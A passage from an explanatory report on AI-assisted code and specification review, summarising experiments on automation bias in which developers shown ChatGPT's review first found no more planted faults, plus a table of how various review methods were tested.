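Developers who started with ChatGPT's review kept 89% of its points on average. They reported more issues in total, but the extra issues were mostly minor. They found no more of the planted faults, which were generally more serious. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

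ChatGPT's reviews alone contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers working alone found about half. If the two had missed faults independently, together they would have found about

1 − 0.50 × 0.58 = 71%.

Developers who had ChatGPT's review found about 50% of the planted faults, as one would expect if they had added almost nothing to those ChatGPT had listed. Their comments clustered around the lines ChatGPT had mentioned, while developers without an AI review commented on a wider range of places. In one program, ChatGPT missed that a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16.

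The calculation is rough because it mixes medians and means and uses few reviews. ChatGPT may also have found mainly the faults that developers would have found anyway. Still, the pattern resembles the omission errors in the flight experiments. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has finished their own. They did not test this, but it is much like the forcing function in which people decide first.

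Directing a reviewer's attention can sometimes help. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which existing review comments helped people find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have missed. In another experiment, by Fregnan and colleagues, people were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. A tool that puts the specification at the top of a long change might therefore help, provided reviewers don't treat everything below it as safe.

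There is also good evidence that AI reviewers can find faults people have missed, as the AI audits of the *Annals* theorems did. Garg's project found minor bugs in published papers, including unstated assumptions and true theorems with incorrect proofs. One strict inequality, for example, held only if certain probabilities stayed away from 0 and 1.

These successes differ from Tufano's experiment in two ways. The *Annals* audits came after people had finished their own review, so the AI could not have narrowed their search. They also used models from 2026, while Tufano and colleagues used GPT-4. Either difference, or both, could explain the better result. Reports of faults found also leave out the faults the AI missed. A better AI reviewer would miss fewer faults, but a person who checks only what it flags would miss all of those too.

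Putting the AI second may make reviewers less careful, because they know it will check everything after them. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, propose that reviewers supervise several specialised agents, and list automation bias among the problems still to solve. A project could test whether its human reviewers still find faults on their own by planting a few and recording what people find before they see the AI's comments.

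### What each test measured

The methods have had very different kinds of tests:

| Method | Measured on people | Tested on formal specifications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting, asking or deciding first | Fewer wrong suggestions followed | No |
| Highlighted path in a maze | Fewer wrong suggestions followed, on hard mazes | No |
| Confirming tests | More correct judgments of programs | No |
| Live display of values | Fewer failed checks, not significant | No |
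| Code translated into structured English | Pass rate and ratings from eight people | No |
| Tests of a contract | Only success at writing verified programs | Yes, with software finding the faults |
| Examples from STL Debugger | Only the authors' impressions | Used on them, without an experiment |
| Translation back from Lean | Nothing yet | Used on them, without an experiment |
| AI review before the person's own | No more planted faults found | No |

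The review methods with the best evidence from human studies have not been tested on specifications, and there is little or no evidence of how well reviewers do with methods designed for specifications. Reviewers' ratings of the methods can't fill this gap, because people do not reliably prefer the methods that help them catch errors.
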